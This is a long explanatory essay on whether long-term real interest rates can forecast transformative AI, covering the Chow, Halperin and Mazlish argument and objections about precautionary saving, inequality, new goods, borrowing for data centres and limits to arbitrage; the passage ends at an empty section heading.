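# Can interest rates forecast advanced AI? The objections from forums and economics blogs

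## The argument from low interest rates to distant AI

The interest-rate argument about advanced AI uses the prices of long-term government bonds to estimate how soon investors expect the technology to arrive. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made it on 10 January 2023 in *AGI and the EMH*, a post on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The post is about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They argued that if investors expected such AI within about 30 years, long-term interest rates would be far higher than they were. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the bond market was badly wrong.

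The post drew more than a hundred comments, some from people with much shorter AI timelines (estimates of when transformative AI will arrive). The authors later turned it into an academic paper, which they were still revising in June 2026.

### Real interest rates and efficient markets

Lenders care about what their money will buy when they get it back. If a bond pays 4% a year while prices rise by 3%, the lender's purchasing power grows by only about 1%. That 1% is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. With an ordinary bond, nobody knows the real rate in advance, because nobody knows future inflation. To work out what real rate investors expected, an economist has to guess what inflation they expected.

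Inflation-linked bonds remove most of the guesswork from measuring real interest rates. The government raises their payments in line with consumer prices, so a buyer knows from the start roughly how much purchasing power the bond will return. The bond's yield, the yearly return to someone who buys at today's price and holds it to the end, therefore directly measures the real rate. When investors want fewer bonds, the price falls and the yield rises. The United States has issued these bonds, known as TIPS, since 1997. They are an imperfect measure because they trade less easily than ordinary bonds and their holders want some compensation for the risk that rates will move.

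The argument also relies on the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by using it. Anyone who thinks a bond is too expensive has a reason to sell it, and selling lowers the price until it looks right. Prices can still be wrong under this hypothesis. Chow and colleagues grant that the current price of any security is "almost certainly wrong", but hold only that no better guess is available.

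They supported this with two anecdotes. After the Challenger space shuttle exploded, traders appear to have identified the responsible contractor before any definitive information was public. In the 1950s the economist Armen Alchian, then at the research institute RAND, identified lithium as an ingredient of the hydrogen bomb from a 461% jump in the share prices of lithium producers. Both stories concern individual companies and events that had already happened, so they are weak evidence that bond traders can forecast 30 years ahead. The authors themselves listed tests of long-range market forecasts among the work still to be done.

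### From AI to interest rates

The first premise is that transformative AI leads to one of two extremes. Aligned AI, which does what people want, causes explosive growth. Unaligned AI, which pursues other goals, causes human extinction. Explosive growth here means at least 30% a year, a threshold borrowed from the researcher Tom Davidson.

People have less reason to save if they expect advanced AI to make them rich or kill them. Most people prefer to spread their spending evenly over time, which economists call consumption smoothing. This preference follows from the declining marginal utility of money, which means that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Someone who expects to be very rich in ten years therefore gains little by saving for that date and would do better to spend the money now, as would someone who expects to be dead by then and so would gain nothing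 from saving.

When people save less and try to borrow more, lenders become scarce, and the real interest rate has to rise until enough people are willing to lend. A standard formula in macroeconomics, the Ramsey rule, puts the two motives together:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate over the same period. ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future, which covers both impatience and the chance of not being alive to enjoy it. σ (sigma) measures how strongly people want to smooth their spending over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Extinction risk raises ρ instead, so a 10% yearly risk adds about ten percentage points to the real rate.

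Actual rates were far below such figures. The US 30-year real rate was below zero as recently as March 2022, averaged 0.7% over that year, and ended it at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. Real rates had never gone above 5% in any country in the paper's sample.

The argument uses bond yields rather than the more obvious indicator, the share prices of AI companies, because a high share price can reflect hopes of aligned AI but not fear of extinction. AI companies might also be privately owned, or might not keep the profits. Even good news for growth has an unclear effect on shares, since it raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them. On this theory, bond yields rise in all of these cases.

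### Adding uncertainty

The jump from 3% to 31% is only an illustration, since nobody expects 30% growth with certainty. For a more realistic estimate, Chow and colleagues built a small model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. They took the chances from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra: 2% a year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. The economy grows by 1.8% a year until the AI arrives. The AI then has a 15% chance of being unaligned, which is the median estimate of the philanthropic FTX Future Fund. If it is unaligned, humanity dies out; otherwise growth jumps to 30%.

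Without any prospect of transformative AI, the model predicts a 30-year real rate of 2.8%. With Cotra's yearly probabilities, which add up to a better than 60% chance of arrival within the 30 years, it predicts 5.9%. The rate doesn't rise further because the marginal utility of savings is highest in the futures where AI never comes and people are still fairly poor, so those futures weigh heavily in what a saver will accept today. Shorter timelines make those futures less likely, and the predicted rate climbs steeply.

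| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's figures) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The probability that AI is aligned has little effect on the predicted interest rate. Increasing the chance of unaligned AI from 0% to 100% raises the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because after a decade of 30% growth an extra dollar is worth almost as little to its owner as it would be after extinction.

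The authors acknowledged that the model overestimates interest rates, since it gives 2.8% without AI when the true figure was 1.6%, and they asked readers to look at the differences between scenarios instead of the levels. When they also added a 20% chance that the economy stops growing by 2053, Cotra's figures raised the rate by 2.1 points.

The argument is strongest for the bottom two rows of the table. A rise of 13 points, or even 6.5, would have been impossible to miss, which is why the authors wrote that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years. The smaller rises in the top rows would be harder to detect. During 2022 alone, the US 30-year real rate rose by two points, which the authors attributed to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. A half-point rise from a 10% chance of transformative AI could easily go unnoticed among swings of that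 size.

### Do interest rates really predict growth?

The theory needs evidence that interest rates move with growth. Chow and colleagues plotted the yields of inflation-linked bonds in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada against growth over the next 10 years, and also over 15 and 20 years for the US and the UK. Higher yields were followed by higher growth. If the fitted line is taken "far too seriously", as they put it, the US 10-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 implied average growth of 2.6% over the following decade.

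A second comparison set nominal interest rates on ordinary bonds from 39 countries against growth in nominal GDP, with data going back as far as 1954. The relationship was again positive. The paper reasonably treats this as much weaker evidence, because high inflation pushes up both nominal rates and nominal GDP, so the two could rise together even if real growth had no effect.

They found almost no direct evidence for the extinction half of the theory, so they turned to studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future, but they don't show how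 much a threat to everyone at once would move interest rates.

The evidence on growth has a statistical weakness, which the authors conceded and a commenter raised. Each point on their charts covers ten years or more, so neighbouring points share most of their data. The US yields begin in 1999, so they cover only two non-overlapping decades. Rates and growth also change slowly, and two series that drift in the same direction for 20 years will look related even if neither affects the other.

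In the discussion under *AGI and the EMH*, a commenter who trades interest rates for a large hedge fund suggested that profitable investment opportunities explain both high growth and high rates, and that consumers' wish to smooth their spending may have little to do with it. When firms can earn more on new projects than they pay on loans, they borrow to invest, and their borrowing pushes rates up. The trader thought that software, which costs almost nothing to copy, could bring growth without a surge of borrowing. That part of the objection looks weaker now that the large US technology companies are spending so much on building AI.

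Another commenter posted a chart of 800 years of Bank of England data and called the relationship between rates and growth "strongly negative". Real rates fell over those centuries, while growth eventually picked up. Chow and colleagues replied that the old data rest on poor estimates of expected inflation and of default risk, the chance that a government will not repay. In Paul Schmelzing's long series, for example, real rates jump during the Napoleonic wars. Chow and colleagues thought it far more likely that lenders doubted they would be repaid.

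The commenter had also named falling default risk as a possible cause of the long decline, so the two sides were closer on this point than they seemed. The long chart also shares a flaw with the short ones, since it compares one slow trend with another. But if the authors are right that the older data are unusable, that leaves only a few decades of data from a handful of rich countries, none of which came anywhere near 30% growth.

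*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the first version of the academic paper by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, measured real interest rates better. It used surveys in which professional forecasters in up to 89 countries gave their ten-year expectations for inflation and growth, and subtracted the inflation they expected from nominal rates. Many earlier studies had projected past inflation forward, which can be very inaccurate. In September 2023, for example, recent US inflation was 3.7%, while forecasters expected 2.7% for the year ahead. The paper also used the price of insurance against government default to remove default risk.

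They then found that real rates rose when forecasters became more optimistic about growth. On average, one extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real rate about half a point higher, though estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1 point. If that average relationship stayed linear up to 30% growth, it would still add about 15 points to interest rates, but no survey has covered growth anywhere near that high. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the movement in rates. In that version, they had not finished a planned test of cause and effect based on news about patents.

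The wider literature is divided on how growth relates to real rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) note in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that several earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a weak or negative link. Chow and colleagues explain some of these results by arguing that, over a year or two, a central bank that raises rates slows the economy, so high rates go with low growth. They expect high rates to go with high growth only over longer periods, once prices and wages have had time to adjust.

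### What a doubter should do

Chow and colleagues ended their January 2023 post by challenging readers who still believed in short timelines. They wrote that if the market was wrong, these readers could act on their belief in two ways.

They could bet that real rates would rise, most simply by shorting government bonds, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later at a lower price. The bet pays only if other investors change their minds in time. The authors accepted that the bet might fail in a fast takeoff, a jump from ordinary AI to overwhelming AI within days or months.

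They could also borrow now, to spend the money or give it away, for instance to AI safety research. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance of human extinction within a year and can borrow $10 at a real rate of zero. Half the time nobody will be left to repay the loan, so the expected repayment is $5. Borrowing is attractive to this person at any interest rate below 100%. Unlike the bet, a loan does not require other investors to eventually agree with them, but the example assumes that someone will lend on these terms.

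### From forecast to framework

The 2023 academic paper makes a more cautious claim than the post. The post's full title said that markets were not expecting aligned or unaligned AI in the next 30 years, while the paper concludes that watching real interest rates is "a promising framework for forecasting AI timelines". The paper omits the trading advice and the model built on Cotra's figures. It keeps the earlier verdict in a footnote, which says that the growth implied by rates at the end of 2022 was incompatible with aligned transformative AI within ten years.

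The theory became more guarded too. The post had said that explosive growth would raise rates under "every mainstream economic model". In the paper, Chow and colleagues stated a condition: growth raises rates if it lowers the marginal utility of consumption. They named cases where it might not, such as a world in which AI keeps inventing new goods worth buying. They also wrote out a version of the Ramsey rule for an uncertain future:

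r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

In this version, σ is the inverse of the σ in the post, so a higher value means a weaker wish to smooth spending. Var is the variance of growth. The last term represents precautionary saving, the extra money people put aside in case they turn out poor. If AI makes the future much less certain, this term can cancel part or all of the effect of faster growth.

By December 2024 the paper was titled *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. Its abstract, which the blog Climateer Investing reposted in March 2025, still predicted "a large increase in long-term real interest rates" from either kind of AI. Like the 2023 draft's abstract, it also said that higher growth expectations raise long-term rates. Some readers still took the paper as a forecast. In January 2025 Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* summarized its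 argument as being that, if we believe the markets, AGI is not coming for some time.

The newest version dates from June 2026. Andrews and Farboodi report that it keeps the central result, that faster growth and extinction risk push rates in the same direction, and the warning about precautionary saving. An appendix covers models in which rates stay flat or fall even when expected growth rises. Economists have begun to cite the paper in wider debates about interest rates, including Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) in a paper for the Brookings Institution. Other theorists have built models in which advanced AI lowers rates. The puzzle behind the original post was still being discussed in March 2026, when Halperin spoke on a Mercatus Center podcast about, among other topics, why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth were not yet reflected in interest rates.

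## Would transformative AI raise interest rates?

Low bond yields are evidence against short AI timelines only if people who expect transformative AI want to save less. Economists and forum commenters have suggested several reasons why such people might save as much as before, or more. Interest rates also depend on how much firms want to borrow.

### The fear of ending up poor

In a comment under the 2023 post by Chow and colleagues, the economist Phil Trammell pointed out that low rates are consistent with more than one belief. Investors might expect no AI boom, or they might think growth could turn out either very fast or very slow and hold safe bonds as insurance against the slow case. This precautionary saving lowers rates, and the Ramsey rule includes a term for it when growth is uncertain.

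A small chance of becoming poor can outweigh a large chance of becoming rich, because the value of an extra dollar can rise almost without limit as people approach destitution but can't fall below zero however rich they get.

Take a saver with logarithmic utility, which means that an extra dollar is worth half as much to her if she spends twice as much. She has no preference for spending sooner or later. She sees a 90% chance that AI will let her spend ten times as much as today and a 10% chance that it will leave her with a tenth. A dollar is worth a tenth of its present value to her in the rich future and ten times its present value in the poor one. A bond that pays 1 is therefore worth

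0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.09

She would pay 1.09 today to get 1 back later, a negative interest rate, even though she expects on average to spend nine times as much as she does now. The result is very different if the bad outcome is less likely.

| Chance of falling to a tenth of today's spending | Value today of a bond that pays 1 | Total interest until the bond matures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 900% |
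| 1% | 0.20 | about 400% |
| 5% | 0.60 | about 70% |
| 10% | 1.09 | about −8% |

The size of the fall in spending matters as much as its probability. If the bad outcome only halved her spending, a 10% chance of it would still leave total interest at about 245%. Investors would have to fear something close to ruin to cancel the effect of an AI boom on interest rates.

Trammell thought the paper's own figures supported him. He read them as showing that the chance of stagnation added to the model was enough to "mostly offset" AI's effect on rates, but it cut the rise only from about 3 percentage points to 2.1, or by about a third. Stagnation also can't push the real rate in that model below 1%, the rate at which people discount the future. If the economy merely stops growing, nobody becomes poorer than today, so an extra dollar will be worth no more to them than it is now.

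Trammell also made a stronger objection, that the paper had left out the possibility of falling incomes, and that even a small chance of these might cancel the whole rise in interest rates. One of its authors agreed that low rates were consistent with some chance of transformative AI combined with some chance of "a second dark age". But he thought a dark age unlikely and asked what would cause it, suggesting a sudden shortage of new ideas or an unexpectedly fast fall in birth rates as possibilities.

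Another commenter replied that many readers would give stagnation at least a 5% chance. The philosopher William MacAskill had put it at 35% in his book *What We Owe the Future*, and the forecasting group Samotsvety had put it at 5%. But stagnation isn't severe enough to produce the result in the table.

AI could make people poor. A commenter named Jan objected that a choice between 30% growth and extinction was unrealistic for bond traders. Over the next ten years, investors might worry more about AI disrupting an industry, taking jobs or contributing to a war. If such fears dominate, people will save more and borrow less.

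PIMCO, which manages bond funds, takes a similar view. Its *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* argues that AI may increase demand for safe assets over the medium term, and so lower real rates, even if it raises growth in the long run. Bond funds gain when rates fall, so PIMCO has an interest in that conclusion.

### When the gains go to a few

Savers care about their own future spending, which GDP may predict poorly. Trammell noted that an investor could be certain of an AI boom and still worry that a handful of people would get rich while everyone else, including the investor, became poor.

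In their post, Chow and colleagues gave two answers to the objection about inequality. First, interest rates roughly reflect an average across investors weighted by wealth, so if a small elite expects to become very rich, its wish to spend some of that money early will dominate the average. Second, they thought growth of 30% a year would be impossible without benefits for the whole economy. Trammell doubted this second claim and added that other investors might too.

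The hedge-fund trader who commented on the post drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that the rich spend little of each extra dollar, so a surge in their wealth adds to savings and lowers rates. The two sides are partly describing different periods, both of which a 30-year bond covers. People who expect a fortune have a reason to save less before it arrives, whereas the trader was describing what they do with the money afterwards.

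Halperin returned to unequal gains in a September 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast, *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, counting them among the two or three best objections to his argument. He had heard of people who follow AI closely changing their saving in both directions. His colleague Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, was putting less into his children's college savings, while others wanted to save a lot more because the future had become so uncertain.

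He offered an example in which both groups are right. Suppose AI makes many people unemployed over the next five years, and the consumption of the richest 1% then grows quickly for another five. Fear of unemployment lowers interest rates in the first period, and growing consumption among the rich raises them in the second. A ten-year bond averages the two, so its yield still reflects part of the boom. Halperin expects inequality to soar, but he finds it hard to see how an economy growing by 30% a year could leave most people worse off. He compared this scenario to China, where inequality rose sharply over 40 years while poverty fell.

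The 2023 academic paper by Chow and colleagues contains a formula that complicates this defence. It describes an economy in which people can't insure themselves against personal misfortune, such as losing a job:

r = ρ + g/σ − γ

The first two terms are the Ramsey rule, and γ (gamma) is the personal risk facing whoever most wants to save. In the simplest case this risk doesn't depend on economic growth, so faster growth raises rates by as much as it would under the Ramsey rule alone, but from a lower starting point. Jan and Trammell had in mind a world where AI raises both growth (g) and personal risk (γ), so rates could rise or fall.

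The formula also gives the most anxious savers more influence than a wealth-weighted average would, because its rate depends on whoever is keenest to save, rich or not. Real markets probably fall between the two, since anxious people can only buy as many bonds as they can afford.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models of unequal gains from AI, with opposite results for interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that workers' income shifts to AI systems, and that each household's share of those systems depends on its wealth when AI arrives. In this model, interest rates rise substantially before then. His newer paper, whose abstract Marginal Revolution quoted in May 2026, models investors who differ from one another and an AI that automates most human labor. Growth jumps from 2% to 11%, yet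 the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero. Long-term yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if firms adopt AI quickly.

The newer model also predicts that the equity premium, the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, would rise from 6% to more than 20%. This could help to distinguish fear of AI from disbelief in it. In his 2023 comment, Trammell had suggested looking for such a rise, because investors who want insurance will pay more for bonds relative to shares. He thought the premium had been rising, but only weakly.

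### New things to buy

People might also save for the AI era because it will offer better things to spend money on. The economist Nicholas Decker made this case in a passage that Marginal Revolution quoted in January 2025. Growth gives people new goods as well as more of the same ones. If prices stay the same while quality improves greatly, each dollar buys more satisfaction later than it does now. Decker concluded that falling interest rates and high saving could signal that advanced AI is coming.

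Decker's example was television, which has become both cheaper and much better. The example is weaker for inflation-linked bonds because when a television improves but its price stays the same, statisticians try to count that as a price cut. This lowers measured inflation, so the bond pays out fewer dollars. His argument works best for improvements that official price indexes miss and for entirely new goods, which the indexes handle badly.

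Trammell had been making a similar argument for longer. On a podcast by the research institute Epoch AI, he asked listeners to imagine an economy like the Golden Horde's, the Mongol state, in which horses are the only thing to consume. Ten horses are better than five, but no number of horses would give their owner the life of a middle-class American today. An extra dollar is worth little to someone rich in horses because there is nothing else to buy. New goods would make that extra dollar valuable again.

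Trammell (2026) showed in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that measured growth can fall even as people become better off. In one example, people consume only food, whose supply grows by 5% a year, until someone invents string quartets, whose supply grows by 1% a year. People can get only so much satisfaction from food, so over time they shift nearly all their spending to music. Measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%, although everyone has as much food as before and the music as well. AI could likewise transform people's lives without producing the 30% growth that the interest-rate argument assumes.

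New goods would have to be extraordinarily attractive to cancel the effect of such fast growth. Ten years of 30% growth would make people almost 14 times richer. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar would then be worth about a fourteenth as much to them as it is today. New goods could restore its value only by making it about 14 times as useful as it would be if people could buy only today's goods.

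Trammell doesn't think his objection defeats the argument. In his view, new goods have historically slowed the fall in marginal utility without reversing it, and most investors who foresee an AI boom would expect the same to happen again. He therefore still treats low rates as evidence that investors don't expect advanced AI soon. But he told Epoch AI that AI might steer technology towards unusually desirable inventions, such as immortality pills.

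Halperin gave two answers on the Future of Life Institute podcast. The first was that faster growth has gone with higher interest rates in past data, even though new goods kept appearing. The second was that a growth explosion would make people so rich that they could probably afford life extension without having saved for it. The first answer relies on modest correlations from ordinary times, and Halperin knew of no definitive study of how much past growth came from new kinds of goods. The second is convincing if the treatment has a fixed price, but less so if each additional year of life costs more than the last, because people could then spend almost any fortune on it.

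A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site for the rationalist community, suggested that money might also buy influence over the future. If he knew that humanity would have a long and prosperous future, he would invest as much as he could now to have more influence over it. Influence is one of the few things that general abundance can't provide, since one person's share comes at the expense of others. Chow and colleagues discuss a related case in their 2023 paper, in which people care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's. In that case, if AI makes everyone richer at the same rate, nobody gets ahead and interest rates don't change.

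Cheap AI-made goods could also distort American yields directly. US inflation-linked bonds never repay less than their original face value, even if consumer prices fall over the life of the bond. Another commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post by Chow and colleagues pointed out that investors who expected AI to cause lasting deflation would therefore accept a lower quoted yield. One of the authors replied that this was one of the most interesting comments they had received, but that he would bet against it because central banks try hard to prevent deflation. British inflation-linked bonds have no such guarantee and yielded even less than the American ones at the end of 2022, so the guarantee can't be the main reason yields were low.

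### Planning for survival

Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep aligned AI from raising interest rates, but maintain that the prospect of extinction would still raise rates. New goods matter only if people live to enjoy them, so the objection does not apply to extinction.

A LessWrong commenter also questioned this, with an analogy to card games. A player who will lose unless the next card is an ace should play as if it will be an ace, because the decision makes no difference otherwise. By the same reasoning, people who fear extinction should plan for the futures in which they survive.

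He imagined a woman named Alice who sees a 50% chance that the Earth will explode tomorrow. Bob offers her $1 million today in exchange for her $1.5 million vacation home the day after tomorrow. There is a 50% chance she never has to hand over the house, so her expected cost is $750,000 and she seems to gain $250,000. But if the money is no use to her in a single day, she gains nothing if the world ends and loses $500,000 if it doesn't, for an expected loss of $250,000. The disagreement is about how much she can enjoy spending before the world ends.

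One day is too short for a fair test, so a second commenter worked out the answer for five years. Alice has $5 million to spend over 50 years, can move money between years at no interest, and learns of a 50% chance of doom in five years. Her satisfaction in each year is the base-10 logarithm of her spending divided by $100.

| Alice's plan | Expected satisfaction |
|---|---|
| $100,000 every year | 82.5 |
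| $550,000 a year for five years, then $50,000 | 79.4 |
| $182,000 a year for five years, then $91,000 | 82.9 |

The last plan is the best, but it beats steady spending by less than 1%. The commenter concluded that Alice probably wouldn't bother if she had to pay any extra interest to move the money.

Yet the best plan nearly doubles her spending for the next five years. A small gain in satisfaction can come with a very large change in saving, and interest rates depend on saving. For steady spending to be her best plan, a five-year bond would have to pay about 15% a year, enough to double her money and make up for the 50% chance of never collecting it. The objection therefore depends on people not adjusting their plans because they have little to gain. If most people don't adjust, rates may hardly move, but those who do reconsider should save much less.

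Interest rates may respond to expectations of transformative AI even if households do not. Chow and colleagues (2023) cite a model in which consumers ignore the future completely but financial markets look ahead, and the prospect of extinction still affects interest rates. The argument then depends on the foresight of professional investors rather than that of households.

Someone also replied that Alice would more likely spend the money trying to prevent the explosion, and others doubted that $1 million would achieve much. Whether she spends it on parties or prevention makes little difference to interest rates, because she saves less either way.

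There is little evidence on how people behave when they expect the world to end. The commenter who described the card game suggested studying religious movements that set a date for doomsday. Chow and colleagues cite a few papers which found that people who worried more about nuclear war during the Cold War saved less, but they consider those studies severely limited. They also warn that only extinction has a clear effect in theory. People who expect to survive a disaster that destroys wealth have a reason to save more, so rates could fall if investors expected AI to cause a catastrophe that most of them would live through.

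### Borrowing to build

So far the dispute has been about the supply of savings. The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, has looked more at the demand for savings, and his view has changed over time. He had long been sceptical of any theory about interest rates. His "Third Law" holds that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong". Chow and colleagues quoted the law in their post, blamed poor measurement for much of the confusion, and joked that they were badly violating it.

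In *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?*, a Marginal Revolution post from July 2023, Cowen was "less convinced" by standard models, in which AI raises the real interest rate by making capital more productive and so increasing the return on investment. He thought that the owners of capital capture little of the gain from fundamental inventions, and asked whether Gutenberg had been a billionaire. He also noted that real rates had fallen over the centuries despite bursts of high productivity, such as in the 1920s. He expected AI to make some prices fall much faster than others, so people would face different inflation rates and the real interest rate would become harder to measure.

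By March 2024 Cowen expected higher rates. In his Bloomberg Opinion column *AI Could Have A Surprising Effect On Interest Rates*, he argued that an AI boom would require enormous investment in chips, data centers and power plants. He wrote that Northern Virginia alone needed the equivalent of several large nuclear plants to meet its projected demand for energy. AI might then make other projects worthwhile, such as building in the deserts of the American West with water from cheap desalination. He thought advanced AI could raise investment by 5% of US GDP or more, while ageing populations were drawing down their savings. He expected real rates to stay high for at least several decades, until the new wealth had replenished savings, though he called all this more a guess than a prediction.

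The column doesn't answer the question it raises about Gutenberg. If competition passes most of the benefits of AI on to consumers, investors may earn no more than usual and have no reason to keep paying higher rates. But companies borrow based on the profits they hope to make, so their spending can push up rates for years before anyone knows who will benefit.

James Miller, an economist who comments on LessWrong, described how the prospect of AI could reduce investment instead. If everyone expects AI to be very good at making some product in five years, companies that were about to borrow money for a factory will cancel it because it would soon be obsolete. The drop in borrowing would lower interest rates. Another commenter compared such companies to students who hesitate to spend years learning translation or accounting because a machine may soon do the work better.

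Both effects can operate at once, since AI companies can borrow heavily while other firms wait. Evidence of the borrowing was clearer in 2026. Halperin said on the Mercatus Center podcast in March that Meta had issued about $27 billion in bonds, and that AI companies' demand for capital was probably already raising rates. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Horwich (2026) agreed that data-center construction was pushing rates up, but found that weaker housing investment was offsetting the effect for the time being.

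Even a clear rise in rates from this source would be hard to interpret as a forecast of transformative AI. A company borrows to build a data center if it expects enough customers over the next several years, even if it doesn't expect 30% growth or human extinction. A large but ordinary investment boom would raise rates in the same way.

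## Could an informed investor profit from the bet?

Even if the prospect of transformative AI would raise interest rates, bond yields can reveal it only if someone who sees it coming has a reason to trade on that knowledge. Economists use the term "limits to arbitrage" for the costs, risks and incentives that keep informed traders from correcting a wrong price. Chow and colleagues allowed for such limits in their post but doubted they would be strong enough to keep bonds mispriced, while several readers thought they would be.

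### Nobody left to collect

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In his comments under the post, he said that if an infallible being told you the world would end in 2030, you would be right to stop saving for retirement, but it wouldn't follow that you could make money by betting on higher interest rates.

His argument starts with why prices contain forecasts. A trader who expects a company to report large profits buys its shares now so that she can sell them at a higher price once everyone has seen the report, and spend the gain. Her forecast affects today's price only because a later public event will lead others to agree with her. Yudkowsky made the same point about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. They can bet on what an experiment or a judge will report about whether potassium causes weight loss, but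 not on the causal effect itself, because nobody can observe it directly.

If AI kills everyone in a fast takeoff, investors never get the chance to agree that the pessimists were right. A trader who saw it coming could profit only if most of the market came to share her fear early enough for her to collect and enjoy a bonus. Yudkowsky thought this extremely unlikely even after a clear warning, because people seldom agree about what will happen in two to four years. He thought an approaching asteroid would be different because everyone could agree that it was coming.

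Professional traders also have little reason to bet on doom, because they would lose their jobs if they were wrong and wouldn't live to spend the profits if they were right. Yudkowsky imagined that a week before the end of the world, the best-informed bond traders would take their holidays early to be with their families and still place no trades.

On this view, low yields show only that informed traders don't expect belief in imminent doom to become widespread in the next few years. Yields would be just as low if doom were likely but few people expected it.

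Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could predict how interest rates would react to a strange event, even with advance knowledge of it. He said he would have had no prediction for the Cuban missile crisis. A commenter then posted a chart of US government bonds around President Kennedy's address of 22 October 1962, taken from a paper that Chow and colleagues had cited. Yields seemed to have hardly moved, though the commenter wasn't sure he had understood the chart. If he had, either investors weren't very frightened or fear of annihilation affects yields less than the theory predicts.

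### Nobody who needs the money

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't cover aligned AI, because investors who live through an AI boom could still settle their bets. In April 2023 an EA Forum user named Jakob extended it to that case. He accepted for the sake of argument that transformative AI brings either extinction or enormous wealth for every investor. On that assumption, the winner of a bet on AI would be either dead or so rich that the winnings would hardly matter.

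He illustrated this with an imaginary machine that takes $1 and later pays out $100, plus fair compensation for the wait. A patient investor would value the machine at $99 today, whatever the payment date.

Suppose the machine pays out one day after transformative AI arrives. Whoever owns it on that day gains nothing, so nobody should buy it the day before. The owner on the day before therefore can't sell it, so it is worthless to them too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier owner, back to the present. Only someone who hoped to resell it to a buyer who had missed this reasoning would pay anything for it.

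A 30-year bond is a machine of this kind if AI arrives before the bond matures. If everyone knew that, nobody would want the bond, so its price would collapse and its yield would soar, as Chow and colleagues predicted. Jakob disagrees with them about what happens when only a few people know.

The few informed investors could raise interest rates by saving less or by betting heavily against bonds. Jakob thought they would have no reason to bet, and that their own saving was too small to matter. He put the world's assets at $500 trillion or more and its annual savings at a quarter to a third of world GDP, so even billionaires couldn't spend enough to noticeably change rates. He thought rates would rise only if perhaps tens of millions of people saved less. He concluded that interest rates are more like a poll of the upper middle class in America and Europe than of the best-informed investors.

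A commenter objected that money might keep some of its value. Even if everyone had a trillion dollars, someone with a quadrillion could have more prestige and political power, or perhaps buy a galaxy. In that case, reasoning backward from AI's arrival supports the bet. If consumers will cut their saving one day before AI arrives, traders should short bonds two days before, which gives other traders a reason to short them three days before, and so on.

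Jakob replied that defenders of the interest-rate argument were contradicting themselves. If people will still want more money after AI arrives, they have less reason to stop saving now, and rates needn't rise. His reply is strong, but money can lose some of its value to people without losing all of it. With logarithmic utility, ten years of 30% growth would cut the value of an extra dollar to about a fourteenth. An investor would still accept a sure bet that paid out afterwards if it returned more than 14 times her stake, but bond trades rarely offer anything like that.

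### Profiting before the end

Chow and colleagues replied that the objection would rule out every bet against a wrong price, because all such bets depend on other investors eventually agreeing. A short position also pays off as soon as they do, which could be years before AI arrives.

One reply in the thread compared the bet to buying Google shares in the belief that the company will pay a $1 trillion dividend in 2030. If other investors realize this before 2030, the share price rises and the buyer can sell at a profit. If they never do, she still receives the dividend. Similarly, someone who shorts bonds gains if rates rise before the world ends. If rates don't rise, she still has the cash from selling the bonds and never has to buy them back.

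The comparison fails if the market never corrects the price. The Google investor can spend her dividend, but a short seller usually has to leave the proceeds with her broker as collateral and add more if bond prices rise, so she would die without having spent the money. Most bets on a wrong price pay something even without a correction, such as a dividend or a final repayment, but this one doesn't. Yudkowsky's objection therefore rules out only bets that depend entirely on other people changing their minds.

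An informed investor may well profit from the bet in time to spend the money. One commenter expected AI to speed up growth and increase dangers such as terrorism and war before any fast takeoff, so interest rates would rise while traders could still enjoy their profits. Another found it absurd to suppose that traders would fail to notice when "the artists are storming parliament, the accountants are on the dole". Chow and colleagues had made a similar point in their post, writing that only someone who both expects a fast takeoff and is very sceptical of efficient markets would refuse the bet.

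Jakob thought the bet could fail even without an overnight takeoff. AI might be ten years away, and most people might realize it was coming only one to three years before it arrived. An investor who bet today would wait seven to nine years for her profit and then have little time to use it. One commenter described the outcome as an eight-figure fortune with three years of normal life left.

The same long wait would interfere with how markets usually correct themselves. Normally, a trader with better judgment profits repeatedly until she is rich enough to move the price, or until others notice and copy her. A critic in the thread pointed out that AI might allow only one or two rounds of this. If rates stayed flat for 15 years and began to rise five years before AI arrived, the price would be wrong for those 15 years, and nobody would have profited during that time from betting on a rise.

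### Borrowing against the end of the world

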